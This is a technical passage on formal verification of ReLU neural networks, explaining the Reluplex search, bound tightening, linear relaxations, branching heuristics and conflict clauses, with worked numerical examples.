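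Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active and inactive ReLUs as the certificate, which is 300 bits for an ACAS Xu network. Checking it means building and solving the linear program for that combination, which takes polynomial time. The argument also fills the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial length, so Sälzer and Lange conclude that whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does too.

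Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that every violation of local robustness also has a certificate of this kind if distance is measured by the maximum norm or the sum of absolute differences, both of which keep the query linear.

An UNSAT answer has no comparable certificate, because a proof has to rule out every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, no proof format can give every UNSAT answer a proof of polynomial length.

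### Why small boxes are easier

The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. Without activation functions, a network is one large weighted sum, and Wurm notes that checking robustness then takes only a few linear programs. With k ReLUs, there are at most 2ᵏ linear programs to solve. If k is bounded, 2ᵏ is too, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs or linear constraints the query has. Sälzer and Lange state this result as a corollary.

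ReLUs that a small box fixes do not count towards k. If x in the toy network only ranges from 0.43 to 0.48, the sum 20x − 10 stays between −1.4 and −0.4, so the ReLU is fixed as inactive and the query is a single linear program. The ReLUs that the box does not fix determine the worst case:

| ReLUs not fixed | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ |
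| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

A larger box leaves more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, and each additional one can double the solver's work. So a proof for a small δ can take seconds, while a proof for a larger δ around the same point can take hours.

An earlier method, which Katz and colleagues discuss, needed only one linear program because it was limited to neighbourhoods so small that no ReLU switches between its two linear pieces. If the sum inside a ReLU is 0 at the chosen input, there may be no neighbourhood small enough.

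### Other activation functions

Everything so far also holds for activation functions other than ReLU, as long as they are piecewise linear, meaning they consist of finitely many straight pieces.

| Function | Cases |
|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0.01z (or another small multiple) |
| Max-pooling of k values | one case for each value that may be the largest |
| Absolute value | z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = −z |
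| Sign | z ≥ 0 and h = 1, or z < 0 and h = −1 |

Like a ReLU network, a network with n leaky ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of linear pieces. Max-pooling over four values has four cases instead of two, so the number of combinations grows faster. Katz and colleagues expected in 2017 that the mechanism of Reluplex would extend to max-pooling. Sälzer and Lange's proof of membership in NP covers every piecewise linear activation function, including the sign function, which jumps at 0 and needs a strict inequality.

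The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 in a smooth curve, and tanh is a stretched and shifted version of it. Unlike ReLU, neither is made of a finite number of straight pieces, so a network that uses them cannot be reduced to a finite list of linear programs.

It is not known whether an exact method is possible for networks with smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) covers networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. It proves that an algorithm can decide every query about such networks if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether the second algorithm exists, and the question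 has been open since the 1950s. Isac and colleagues knew of no verification algorithm for smooth activation functions that is guaranteed to finish with a correct answer.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites a result by Wurm that exact verification with some other curved functions, including arctan, is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is probably harder than any problem in NP. Allowing a small error makes the problem easier. Isac and colleagues note that computing the range of a network's output is NP-complete for sigmoid as well as for ReLU if the answer only has to be correct up to a chosen tolerance.

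One early approach replaced each sigmoid with a piecewise linear approximation and refined it whenever a counterexample turned out to be false. According to Katz and colleagues, this approach handled networks of at most 20 hidden units. In 2018, Kuper and colleagues judged that verification scaled far better for ReLUs and max-pooling than for sigmoids, and recommended considering this when designing a network.

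Solvers now commonly enclose the sigmoid curve between straight lines. If the bounds show that z lies between 0 and 2, for example, the curve lies above the straight line between its end points and below the tangent at z = 1. These two lines give a linear relaxation, which allows every true pair of z and h but also some false ones. If the query has no solution even with the false pairs, it has none without them, so an UNSAT answer is as valid as for a ReLU network. But a solution may rely on a false pair, so the solver has to run the network on the solution's input to check.

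If it is false, the solver can split the range and draw new lines. Splitting at z = 1 reduces the largest gap between the curve and the lower line from about 0.041 to about 0.012. Further splits narrow the gap but never close it. For a ReLU, one split at 0 closes the gap, because the function is a straight line on each side. A solver for sigmoid networks can therefore prove many properties, but it may keep splitting forever where the best two scores come arbitrarily close to a tie.

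*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes linear relaxations as the standard way current solvers, including Marabou, handle non-linear activation functions. The solvers also try relaxations on ReLUs before any case split, because relaxations take little computation. Case splits are still used mainly for piecewise linear functions, although Shmuel and Katz mention that others have applied them successfully to general activation functions.

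## How Reluplex searches

Reluplex keeps a list with one value for every variable in the query and corrects it step by step. The first list usually contains errors, which are values outside their limits or ReLU outputs that don't match their inputs. Correcting one error often causes another elsewhere in the network. The solver returns SAT when no errors remain, and UNSAT when it can show that every possible list contains an error.

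Most of Reluplex's steps come from the simplex method, a 1947 algorithm that is still the most popular way to solve linear programs. Katz and colleagues added five rules for ReLUs and called the result Reluplex, for "ReLU with Simplex".

### The simplex method

The simplex method normally solves a linear program in two phases. The first finds a solution that satisfies the constraints, and the second improves it until it is the best one. Reluplex leaves out the second phase because verification only requires determining whether a solution exists.

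Dutertre and de Moura's *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006) presents a version of the simplex method's first phase for SMT solvers. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, nearly every leading SMT solver uses it for linear arithmetic, including CVC4, MathSAT, Yices and Z3. Those four solvers did much worse than Reluplex in the 2017 comparison, so the simplex method alone does not explain Reluplex's advantage.

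The solver first separates the equations from the limits. For each linear constraint, it introduces an auxiliary variable that equals the weighted sum, and moves the constant into the limits of that variable. In the toy network, z = 20x − 10 becomes

a = z − 20x, with −10 as both the lower and the upper limit of a.

The solver encodes a comparison of two scores, s_left ≤ s_clear, as another auxiliary variable equal to s_left − s_clear, with an upper limit of 0 and no lower limit. A robustness query for an ACAS Xu network has 305 equations and one such comparison, so the solver adds 306 auxiliary variables to the 610 variables it already has.

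From then on, the solver maintains three things:

- The tableau is a list of equations. Each has a single variable on the left, called a basic variable, and a weighted sum of non-basic variables on the right. At the start, the auxiliary variables are the basic ones.
- The bounds are a lower and an upper limit for every variable, either of which may be infinite.
- The assignment gives every variable its current value, which is 0 at the start.

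When every variable is 0, all the equations in the tableau hold because none contains a constant. Every later step keeps them true, so the only possible violations are values outside their bounds.

If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the solver changes it to a value within its bounds and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. This step is called an update. If the non-basic variable rises by d, each basic variable that depends on it rises by c·d, where c is the non-basic variable's coefficient in that basic variable's equation.

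A basic variable has no value of its own to change, because its equation determines it. If it is out of bounds, the solver looks in that equation for a non-basic variable that can push it the right way. When the basic variable is too small, there are two kinds of candidate:

- a non-basic variable with a positive coefficient that is still below its upper bound, or
- a non-basic variable with a negative coefficient that is still above its lower bound.

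When the basic variable is too large, the directions reverse. The solver then performs a pivot, swapping the roles of the two variables by solving the equation for the non-basic variable and substituting the result into every other equation. The pivot changes no values, but the variable that was out of bounds is now non-basic, so an update can bring it to its bound.

In the toy network with x between 0.43 and 0.48, x, z and a all start at 0. An update raises x to 0.43, which makes a = −8.6, 1.4 above its upper bound of −10. The solver can lower a by lowering z, which has no lower bound. It pivots a with z to get z = 20x + a, then sets a to −10. This makes z = −1.4, and every variable is now within its bounds.

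Next, suppose the query also requires the ReLU to be active, so z must be at least 0. Since x can still rise, the solver pivots z with x to get

x = 0.05z − 0.05a.

The solver sets z to 0, and x becomes 0.5, which is above its upper bound of 0.48. To lower x, the solver would have to lower z or raise a. But z is already at its lower bound and a at its upper bound, so there is no candidate for a pivot, and the solver returns UNSAT.

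The last equation proves that the answer is right, because z ≥ 0 and a ≤ −10 make x at least 0.5 in every solution, while the query allows at most 0.48. The same reasoning works for any failure. If no variable in the equation can move the basic variable closer to the bound it violates, its current value is as close as the other variables' bounds allow, and it still violates that bound. Dutertre and de Moura explain each contradiction by listing the bounds that appear in the equation, since those bounds are enough to cause it.

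The solver can end up repeating the same series of pivots forever. Bland's rule prevents this by putting all the variables in a fixed order. Whenever several basic variables are out of bounds, or several non-basic variables could correct one of them, the solver picks the first in the order. Dutertre and de Moura state as a theorem that, with this rule, their procedure always terminates. *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* notes that choosing each pivot locally, without an overall measure of progress, makes the method slow on some problems.

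### Five rules for ReLUs

The simplex part of Reluplex treats the input z and the output h of a ReLU as unrelated variables, except that h has a lower bound of 0. It may therefore reach an assignment such as z = 0 and h = 0.5, which satisfies every equation and bound but could not be produced by a ReLU. Katz and colleagues allow such violations temporarily and handle them with the following rules.

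| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | h ≠ max(0, z), z is non-basic, h ≥ 0 | changes z to h |
| Update_f | h ≠ max(0, z), h is non-basic | changes h to max(0, z) |
| PivotForRelu | z or h is basic, and its equation contains a non-basic variable with a non-zero coefficient | swaps the two variables |
| ReluSplit | the lower bound of z is negative and its upper bound is positive | creates two branches, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0 |
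| ReluSuccess | every variable is within its bounds and h = max(0, z) for every ReLU | returns SAT |

The b and f in Update_b and Update_f stand for "backward" and "forward", because z connects to the previous layer and h to the next one. If z = 0 and h = 0.5, Update_b raises z to 0.5, so values in the earlier layers have to change, whereas Update_f lowers h to 0, so values in the later layers have to change. Update_b requires h ≥ 0 because a ReLU never outputs a negative value.

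Both rules can change only a non-basic variable. If z and h are both basic, PivotForRelu first makes one of them non-basic by swapping it with a non-basic variable. Unlike an ordinary simplex pivot, it doesn't require that variable to have slack within its bounds, since the swap's only purpose is to make an update possible.

The ReluSplit rule splits a ReLU into an active case and an inactive case. The condition on the bounds limits the rule to ReLUs that could still be either. Both branches include z = 0, where the two cases give the same output.

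### An example without a split

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

- z₁ = x and h₁ = max(0, z₁)
- z₂ = −x and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

According to the 2017 paper, the output always equals the input, but these equations compute the absolute value of x. For x = −1, the second ReLU outputs 1, and so does the network. This doesn't affect the example, because the query only allows inputs from 0 to 1, where x and its absolute value are the same. The output can therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, as the query requires, so the answer should be SAT.

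The initial tableau contains three auxiliary variables, each with 0 as both bounds:

- a₁ = −x + z₁
- a₂ = x + z₂
- a₃ = −h₁ − h₂ + y

The other bounds are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1, h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0, while z₁ and z₂ can take any value. The table shows the assignment after every step.

| Step | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
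| 1. Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot a₃ with h₁, update a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Update_b on the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Pivot a₁ with x, update a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Pivot a₂ with z₂, update a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Step 1.** At the start, only y is out of bounds. It is non-basic, so the solver raises it to 0.5. This also raises a₃ to 0.5, above its upper bound of 0.

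**Step 2.** Since a₃ is basic, the solver has to pivot. It swaps a₃ with h₁, because raising h₁ lowers a₃ and h₁ has no upper bound. The third equation becomes h₁ = −h₂ + y − a₃, and setting a₃ back to 0 makes h₁ = 0.5. Every variable is now within its bounds, but the first ReLU has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5.

**Step 3.** Because z₁ is non-basic and h₁ is positive, Update_b can raise z₁ to 0.5. Both ReLUs are now correct, but a₁ has risen to 0.5 because x is still 0 and no longer equals z₁.

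**Step 4.** The solver pivots a₁ with x, which gives x = z₁ − a₁, and substitutes this into the second equation to get a₂ = z₁ + z₂ − a₁. Setting a₁ to 0 raises x to 0.5, but it also raises a₂ to 0.5.

**Step 5.** Pivoting a₂ with z₂ gives z₂ = −z₁ + a₁ + a₂. Setting a₂ to 0 makes z₂ = −0.5. The second ReLU now has a negative input and an output of 0, which satisfies its constraint.

Every variable is now within its bounds and both ReLU constraints hold, so ReluSuccess returns SAT with x = 0.5 and y = 0.5. The solver never had to assume that either ReLU was active or inactive, whereas a search through all the cases would have solved up to four linear programs.

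### How repairs can go round in circles

The example goes smoothly partly because the solver made a lucky choice in step 4. It had to lower a₁ = −x + z₁ and did so by raising x. It could instead have lowered z₁, which has no lower bound, but that would have set z₁ back to 0 and undone the repair from step 3.

After this choice, z₁ and h₁ are both basic, so the solver must apply PivotForRelu before it can repair the ReLU again. It can swap z₁ with a₁, which restores the tableau and assignment from the end of step 2. The solver could then repeat the same three steps forever: Update_b raises z₁, a pivot and an update lower it again, and PivotForRelu restores the old tableau.

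Bland's rule does not prevent this loop, because it only guarantees that each run of simplex steps ends, and here each run already ends after one pivot. If z₁ comes before x in the order, the rule leads to the unlucky choice every time.

Katz and colleagues prevent such loops with a counter for each ReLU. Each use of Update_b, Update_f or PivotForRelu on a ReLU adds one to its counter, and the solver splits the ReLU when the counter reaches five. In the loop above, this happens in the third round. Any fixed number would stop the loop. Five has no theoretical basis, but it worked well in their experiments.

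### Bounds first, then ReLUs, then splits

The program has three parts. A simplex engine, adapted from the open-source solver GLPK, handles the tableau and the updates. A Reluplex engine directs the search and repairs ReLUs, and a small SMT core manages the branches created by splits. They work in a fixed order:

1. Correct every variable that is out of bounds with simplex steps. If this fails, the current branch contains no solution.
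2. If every ReLU is correct too, return SAT.
3. Otherwise, choose an incorrect ReLU. Repair it if its counter is below five, and split it if not.
4. Go back to the first step, because the repair or the split may have put other variables out of bounds.

When a branch fails, the solver goes back to the most recent split with an untried branch. It returns UNSAT for the whole query once every branch has failed. (In practice, it also tightens bounds between these steps, and a contradiction can let it undo several splits at once.)

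Correcting the bounds first saves the solver from working on ReLUs when the linear constraints alone have no solution. This step still takes a lot of work, and Katz and colleagues report that a large network can require millions of pivots.

Waiting before a split helps in different ways for SAT and UNSAT answers. When a counterexample exists, the repairs may lead straight to it, as in the example. When none exists, repairs alone can't prove it, because a failed repair doesn't rule out the assignments that the solver hasn't tried. Only failures of the simplex method can rule out a branch. But the counters still affect which ReLUs the solver splits. If a ReLU breaks again after every repair, the other constraints in the query keep moving its input and output to values that violate it. Katz and colleagues expect the counters to concentrate the splits on such ReLUs.

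*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) classifies Reluplex as a special case of branch and bound, a general method for hard search problems. Branch and bound divides a problem into parts and discards a part as soon as an easier calculation shows that it contains no solution. In Reluplex, the easier calculation is the linear program that remains when the solver ignores the link between z and h in every ReLU it hasn't fixed. At the start of the search, this lets each h take any non-negative value whatever the network's inputs are, so the linear program usually has a solution even if the full query does not.

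### An UNSAT query, and a gap in the printed rules

The same two-ReLU network gives an UNSAT query if the input is limited to between 0 and 0.25 and the output must still be between 0.5 and 1. The linear constraints alone have a solution, for example x = 0, h₁ = 0.5 and y = 0.5. If the solver raises z₁ to match h₁, x must rise to 0.5, which exceeds its upper bound. If it lowers h₁ to match z₁, either y falls below 0.5 or h₂ rises to compensate and violates the second ReLU constraint. Because the repairs never succeed, the counters reach five and the solver splits both ReLUs.

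| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Output | Largest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | y = x | 0.25 |
| active | active | y = x − x | 0 |
| inactive | active | y = −x | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | y = 0 | 0 |

None of the four branches allows an output of 0.5, so the query is UNSAT. In the table, though, each split also fixes the ReLU's output, setting h = z in the active branch and h = 0 in the inactive one. ReluSplit, as Katz and colleagues printed it in 2017, only changes the bounds of z, so taken literally it lets h take any non-negative value in both branches. The assignment with h₁ = y = 0.5 and all other variables at 0 then satisfies the linear constraints in all four branches, since z = 0 is allowed on both sides of a split. The simplex method therefore never reports a failure, and the solver never returns UNSAT.

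A lemma in the paper's appendix leads to the same conclusion. It proves that if any assignment satisfies the initial equations and bounds, even one that violates the ReLUs, the search always has a SAT answer or at least one open branch. The printed rules can therefore return UNSAT only if the linear constraints have no solution before the first split, which contradicts the claim that the rules are complete.

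The Reluplex team later corrected the rule. The active branch now adds the equation h = z to the tableau, and the inactive branch sets both bounds of h to 0. Their lemma now covers only assignments that satisfy the ReLU constraints. The 2017 program must already have linked h to z, because it returned UNSAT for many ACAS Xu queries whose linear constraints alone would almost certainly have had solutions. The mistake was in the written theory, like the faulty gadget in the NP-completeness proof.

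### Why the answers are correct

With the corrected rule, the search is sound and complete, provided that the arithmetic is exact. (The actual program rounds its numbers.)

A SAT answer is correct because no step drops an original constraint. A pivot only rearranges the equations, so the new tableau has the same solutions as the old one. An update changes the basic variables along with the non-basic one, so the equations stay true. The bounds only tighten, and a split only adds constraints. An assignment that passes ReluSuccess therefore satisfies all the equations, bounds and ReLUs of the original query.

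An UNSAT answer is correct because, if the query had a solution, some branch of the search would always contain it. Pivots and updates can't exclude the solution, because they don't change which assignments satisfy the equations and bounds. At a split, the solution's value for z is either at most 0 or at least 0, so it satisfies the new bound on z in at least one of the two branches. It also satisfies that branch's new constraint on h, because it respects every ReLU.

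The simplex method can't fail in that branch. A failure would mean that some basic variable is out of bounds and that no permitted change to the non-basic variables could bring it back. But the solution satisfies the same equations with every variable within its bounds, so setting the non-basic variables to their values in the solution would bring it back. Therefore, if every branch has failed, the query has no solution. The argument for the four robustness queries relied on this soundness.

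Completeness only requires that some way of applying the rules always reaches an answer. Katz and colleagues choose the simplest one, splitting every ReLU at the start. This leaves at most 2³⁰⁰ linear programs, and the simplex method with Bland's rule solves each in finitely many steps.

The search also terminates when it follows the program's order of steps. The solver can repair each ReLU at most five times before splitting it. After the split, the new constraints keep the ReLU's input and output consistent whenever the equations and bounds hold, so it never needs another repair. With 300 ReLUs, any one branch therefore has at most 1,500 repairs and 300 splits. Bland's rule ensures that the simplex steps after each repair or split terminate, and the number of branches is finite.

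## Tightening bounds, splitting cases and learning from contradictions

The search described so far always ends, but with 300 ReLUs it could go through 2³⁰⁰ branches first. In practice, the variables' bounds often fix most ReLUs without a split, and the solver keeps narrowing these bounds as it searches.

### Deriving one bound from others

Each equation in the tableau expresses a basic variable as a weighted sum of non-basic ones, xᵢ = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. This sum is smallest when every variable with a positive coefficient is at its lower bound and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its upper bound. Write l and u for lower and upper bounds, Σ₊ for a sum over the positive coefficients and Σ₋ for a sum over the negative ones. Then every solution satisfies

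- xᵢ ≥ Σ₊ cⱼ·l(xⱼ) + Σ₋ cⱼ·u(xⱼ)
- xᵢ ≤ Σ₊ cⱼ·u(xⱼ) + Σ₋ cⱼ·l(xⱼ).

If either limit is tighter than the current bound on xᵢ, the solver replaces the bound with it and can use it to derive further bounds. This does not depend on the current assignment.

In the toy network, z = 20x + a. With a = −10 and x between 0.43 and 0.48, the formulas bound z between −1.4 and −0.4. Since z must be negative, the ReLU is fixed as inactive. A positive lower bound on z or on h fixes a ReLU as active.

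Bounds on a ReLU's input z also give bounds on its output h when the ReLU is not fixed. Since max(0, z) never falls when z rises, h lies between max(0, l(z)) and max(0, u(z)). If a variable's lower bound ever exceeds its upper bound, the current branch contains no solution.

Tightening bounds takes time, and ordinary simplex programs do it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found that it is worth the time for ReLUs. After every pivot, Reluplex tightens the bounds of the variable that has just become basic, and every few thousand pivots it uses all the equations to tighten bounds.

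### One query, with and without a split

The two-ReLU network from the last section, with z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = h₁ + h₂, computes the absolute value of x. Suppose a query includes the constraint y ≥ 0.5. The table shows the bounds obtained by working forward from x to y for two input ranges.

| Variable | x from 0 to 0.4 | x from −0.4 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
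| z₂ | −0.4 to 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 to 0.4 |
| y | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 |

For x from 0 to 0.4, y is at most 0.4. The query requires y to be at least 0.5, so it is UNSAT, and the solver can determine this without splitting cases or searching for values.

For x from −0.4 to 0.4, the largest true output is still 0.4, but the bounds allow 0.8. They show that h₁ and h₂ can each reach 0.4, but not that h₁ does so at x = 0.4 and h₂ at x = −0.4. A solver that only works forward therefore has to split a ReLU, say the one with input z₁:

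- If it is active, z₁ ≥ 0, so x lies between 0 and 0.4. This is the range in the middle column of the table, and y is at most 0.4.
- If it is inactive, z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0, so x lies between −0.4 and 0. Then h₂ is at most 0.4, and so is y.

Both branches fail, so the query is UNSAT. One split was enough for two ReLUs because assuming a case for one also determined the case for the other.

The solver could have avoided even this split by working backward from the required output. If y is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.4, then h₁ is at least 0.1. Its ReLU must therefore be active, so x is at least 0.1. The same argument for h₂ makes x at most −0.1, which contradicts the first bound on x. The tableau formulas allow this reasoning because a pivot can put h₁ alone on the left of its equation.

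### The triangle relaxation

A linear relaxation also refutes the query without a split. It limits h by an expression in z instead of a constant, which preserves some of the connection between h₁ and h₂. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers uses three constraints for a ReLU whose input lies between a negative l and a positive u:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

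Together they enclose a triangle. Two of its sides are the straight pieces of the ReLU, and the third is the line that joins their far ends. With l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0.5z + 0.2. For the two ReLUs of the example, this means

h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.2 and h₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.2.

When we add the two, x cancels out and y ≤ 0.4 remains, so the query is UNSAT.

In a larger network, a linear-programming solver finds such combinations. Ehlers's program, Planet, also uses the solver to improve the triangles. It minimises and maximises each variable in turn, subject to all the triangles and the negated property. This narrows the bounds, which in turn narrows the triangles, and Planet repeats the process until the bounds hardly change.

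Ehlers tested his linear constraints on 500 robustness queries about a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The network has 21 ReLUs and a max-pooling layer. With a plain encoding, Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical. Adding the constraints to their input made both much faster, and in most cases Gurobi slightly beat Planet. Gurobi had no such constraints in the 2017 comparison on the ACAS Xu networks, so some of the advantage of specialised solvers may come from the bounds they compute, which a general-purpose solver can use just as well.

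### Constraints on several ReLUs together

A triangle describes one ReLU and ignores all the others, and this limits how much triangles can prove. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both sums range from −2 to 2, so the triangles give h₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 and h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1. Added together, these allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 3. The true maximum is 2, because z₁ and z₂ can't both be 2 at x₁ = 1. A joint constraint captures this:

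h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1.

It holds for every input in the range and has a constant of 1, where the two triangles add up to 2.

Computing joint constraints for a whole network is slow, so Shmuel and Katz's extension of Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, computes them for only two or three neurons at a time. It uses a score, adapted from rules for choosing the next split, to estimate which neurons in a layer have the loosest relaxations. It generates four kinds of joint constraint for two neurons and 20 for three, and would need 72 for four. To find the constant in each constraint, it goes through the combinations of cases for the chosen neurons and keeps the loosest result, so that the constraint holds in all of them. It computes joint constraints only before the first split and then relaxes each neuron separately, because repeating the joint calculation in every branch would take too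 long.

Of 344 robustness queries about networks that recognise handwritten digits, Marabou solved 301 with the joint constraints and 202 without them. The average time per solved query fell from 751 to 619 seconds with the constraints, although the two averages cover different sets of queries. Computing constraints for nearly all neurons took so long that Marabou solved only 94 queries.

The gain was uneven. One network with leaky ReLUs accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries, and on a network that combines ReLU, sign and max-pooling functions, both versions solved 18 of 36 queries. None of the networks used ReLUs alone, so we can't infer from these results how large the gain would be on ACAS Xu queries.

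### Removing inputs instead of adding them

A relaxation adds false solutions, so only its UNSAT answers hold for the original query. Katz and colleagues also describe the opposite approach, called under-approximation, which removes some true solutions. Suppose the bounds put a ReLU's input between −0.001 and 5. The ReLU is active over almost all of this range, but the small negative part prevents the solver from fixing it as active. The solver can raise the lower bound to 0, treat the ReLU as active and continue with a simpler query.

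Any solution of the simpler query also solves the original, so a SAT answer is valid. An UNSAT answer may be wrong, because the only counterexample may have had z = −0.0005. The solver therefore has to put the missing part back and search again. Under-approximation is a quick way to look for a counterexample, but it can't prove that an advisory stays the same.

### How many ReLUs need a split

Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, or 30 of the 300 in an ACAS Xu network, the bounds fixed the rest. This is their observation, not a measured average, but their property tests are roughly consistent with it. The maximum split depth, averaged over the networks in each test, ranged from 21 to 69. Thirty nested splits could still produce 2³⁰ branches, or about a billion, but splitting all 300 ReLUs could produce 2³⁰⁰.

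A small δ reduces the number further. In the first hidden layer, each sum is z = w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅ + b. If its value at the centre of the box is z₀, then within the box it stays between

z₀ − δ(|w₁| + … + |w₅|) and z₀ + δ(|w₁| + … + |w₅|).

The ReLU is fixed if this range does not include 0, and halving δ halves the width of the range. In later layers, the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, for the same reason that the bound on y came out as 0.8 instead of 0.4, but a small δ limits how much this error builds up. A smaller δ also shrinks the triangles. The largest gap between a triangle's upper side and the ReLU is at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l), so halving both l and u halves the gap.

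In the toy network at x₀ = 0.48, z₀ is −0.4 and the only weight is 20, so the ReLU stays inactive for any δ below 0.02. At δ = 0.025, z can reach 0.1, so the ReLU could be active or inactive. The bounds still prove the property in both cases, because h is at most 0.1 and clear of conflict therefore scores at most 1.5, below weak left's 2.

The effect is large on the ACAS Xu networks. For one of the five inputs that Katz and colleagues tested, the proof took 14,560 seconds (just over four hours) at δ = 0.1 and 6 seconds at δ = 0.01.

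The choice of which ReLU to split also matters. Reluplex splits those whose constraints keep being violated after repairs. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, show why splitting the ReLU with the widest input range can be a poor choice in a solver based on relaxations. When a relaxation fails to prove a property, it yields a point that violates the property in the relaxed network but often not in the real one. Suppose that at this point one ReLU has an input of 8 in a range from −2 to 18, and another has an input of 0 in a range from −4 to 4. The upper side of the triangle is 1 above the true output for the wide ReLU and 2 above it for the narrow one. If both affect the result equally, splitting the narrow one removes twice as much error.

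Li and colleagues score each ReLU by multiplying this gap by the ReLU's influence on the output. On a deep image-recognition network, the average number of branches fell from 1,699 with a standard rule to 8 with this score. On a wide network, the average rose from 33,533 to 52,884 because a few hard queries needed far more branches than with the standard rule, although the median fell slightly.

They left ACAS Xu out of their tests because networks with few inputs allow a simpler method, which is to halve the input box instead of splitting a ReLU. Each half is smaller, which tightens the bounds of many ReLUs at once. This can work well with five inputs, but an image has hundreds or more, and halving the range of one achieves little.

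### Going back several splits at once

When a branch fails, the latest split may not have caused the failure. Katz and colleagues give an example with eight nested splits. The fifth makes a variable's bounds contradict each other, but the solver only detects this after the eighth, which can easily happen when it doesn't recalculate every bound after every split. Changing the sixth, seventh or eighth split can't remove the contradiction, so the solver undoes all three at once and tries the other case of the fifth. This is called back-jumping. Undoing one split at a time could have meant searching up to seven more branches that all fail for the same reason.

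To jump back, the solver must work out which splits caused the contradiction, a step known as conflict analysis. Suppose the absolute-value network has a second input w between −1 and 1, and a third ReLU, h₃ = max(0, w), that has no effect on y. The query is again y ≥ 0.5 with x between −0.4 and 0.4. A solver that only works forward might split the third ReLU first, assume that it is active, and then split the one with input z₁. Both cases fail, as before, because of the limits on x and the assumptions about z₁. Neither depends on w, so the solver can answer UNSAT straight away. Without conflict analysis, it would assume that the third ReLU is inactive and refute the same two cases again.

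A solver can also store what it has found as a conflict clause, which excludes a combination of cases for the rest of the search. For example, a clause may exclude every case in which ReLU 12 is active and ReLU 40 is inactive. Short clauses are more useful because they exclude more combinations. A clause about two ReLUs rules out a quarter of all combinations, while a clause about 30 rules out about one in a billion.

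Reluplex already had conflict analysis and back-jumping in 2017, but Katz and colleagues left more advanced forms for later. In the same year, Ehlers shortened clauses with elastic filtering. This method allows every assumed case to be violated with a penalty, and uses a linear program to minimize the total penalty. The solver then enforces the assumption with the largest violation and repeats the calculation until no solution remains. The assumptions enforced by then are enough to cause the contradiction, and only these go into the clause. Each clause therefore requires solving several linear programs.

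A solver that produces proofs can skip these extra calculations. When the linear constraints in a branch contradict each other, some weighted sum of the equations must equal 0, but the bounds keep it below 0. Only the bounds that appear in this sum are needed to prove the contradiction. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses this to remove unnecessary steps from Marabou's proofs and suggests deriving conflict clauses in the same way. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) do this in *PICID*. Their program traces each bound in the sum back through the earlier tightening steps to either the limits in the query or an assumption made at a split. The resulting clause rules out that combination of assumptions. CaDiCaL, a separate solver for true-or-false formulas, stores the clauses and uses them to choose the next case.

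### Reusing conflicts in the next query

A binary search over δ sends the solver a series of nearly identical queries, and solvers normally start each one from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) changed Marabou to keep its conflict clauses and load them into CaDiCaL for later queries. In each branch, CaDiCaL compares the cases assumed so far with the stored clauses. This can rule out the branch or leave only one possible case for another ReLU.

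A clause from query A is valid for query B if three conditions hold:

- Both queries concern the same network.
- A allows every input that B allows.
- Every output that counts as a violation in B also counts as one in A.

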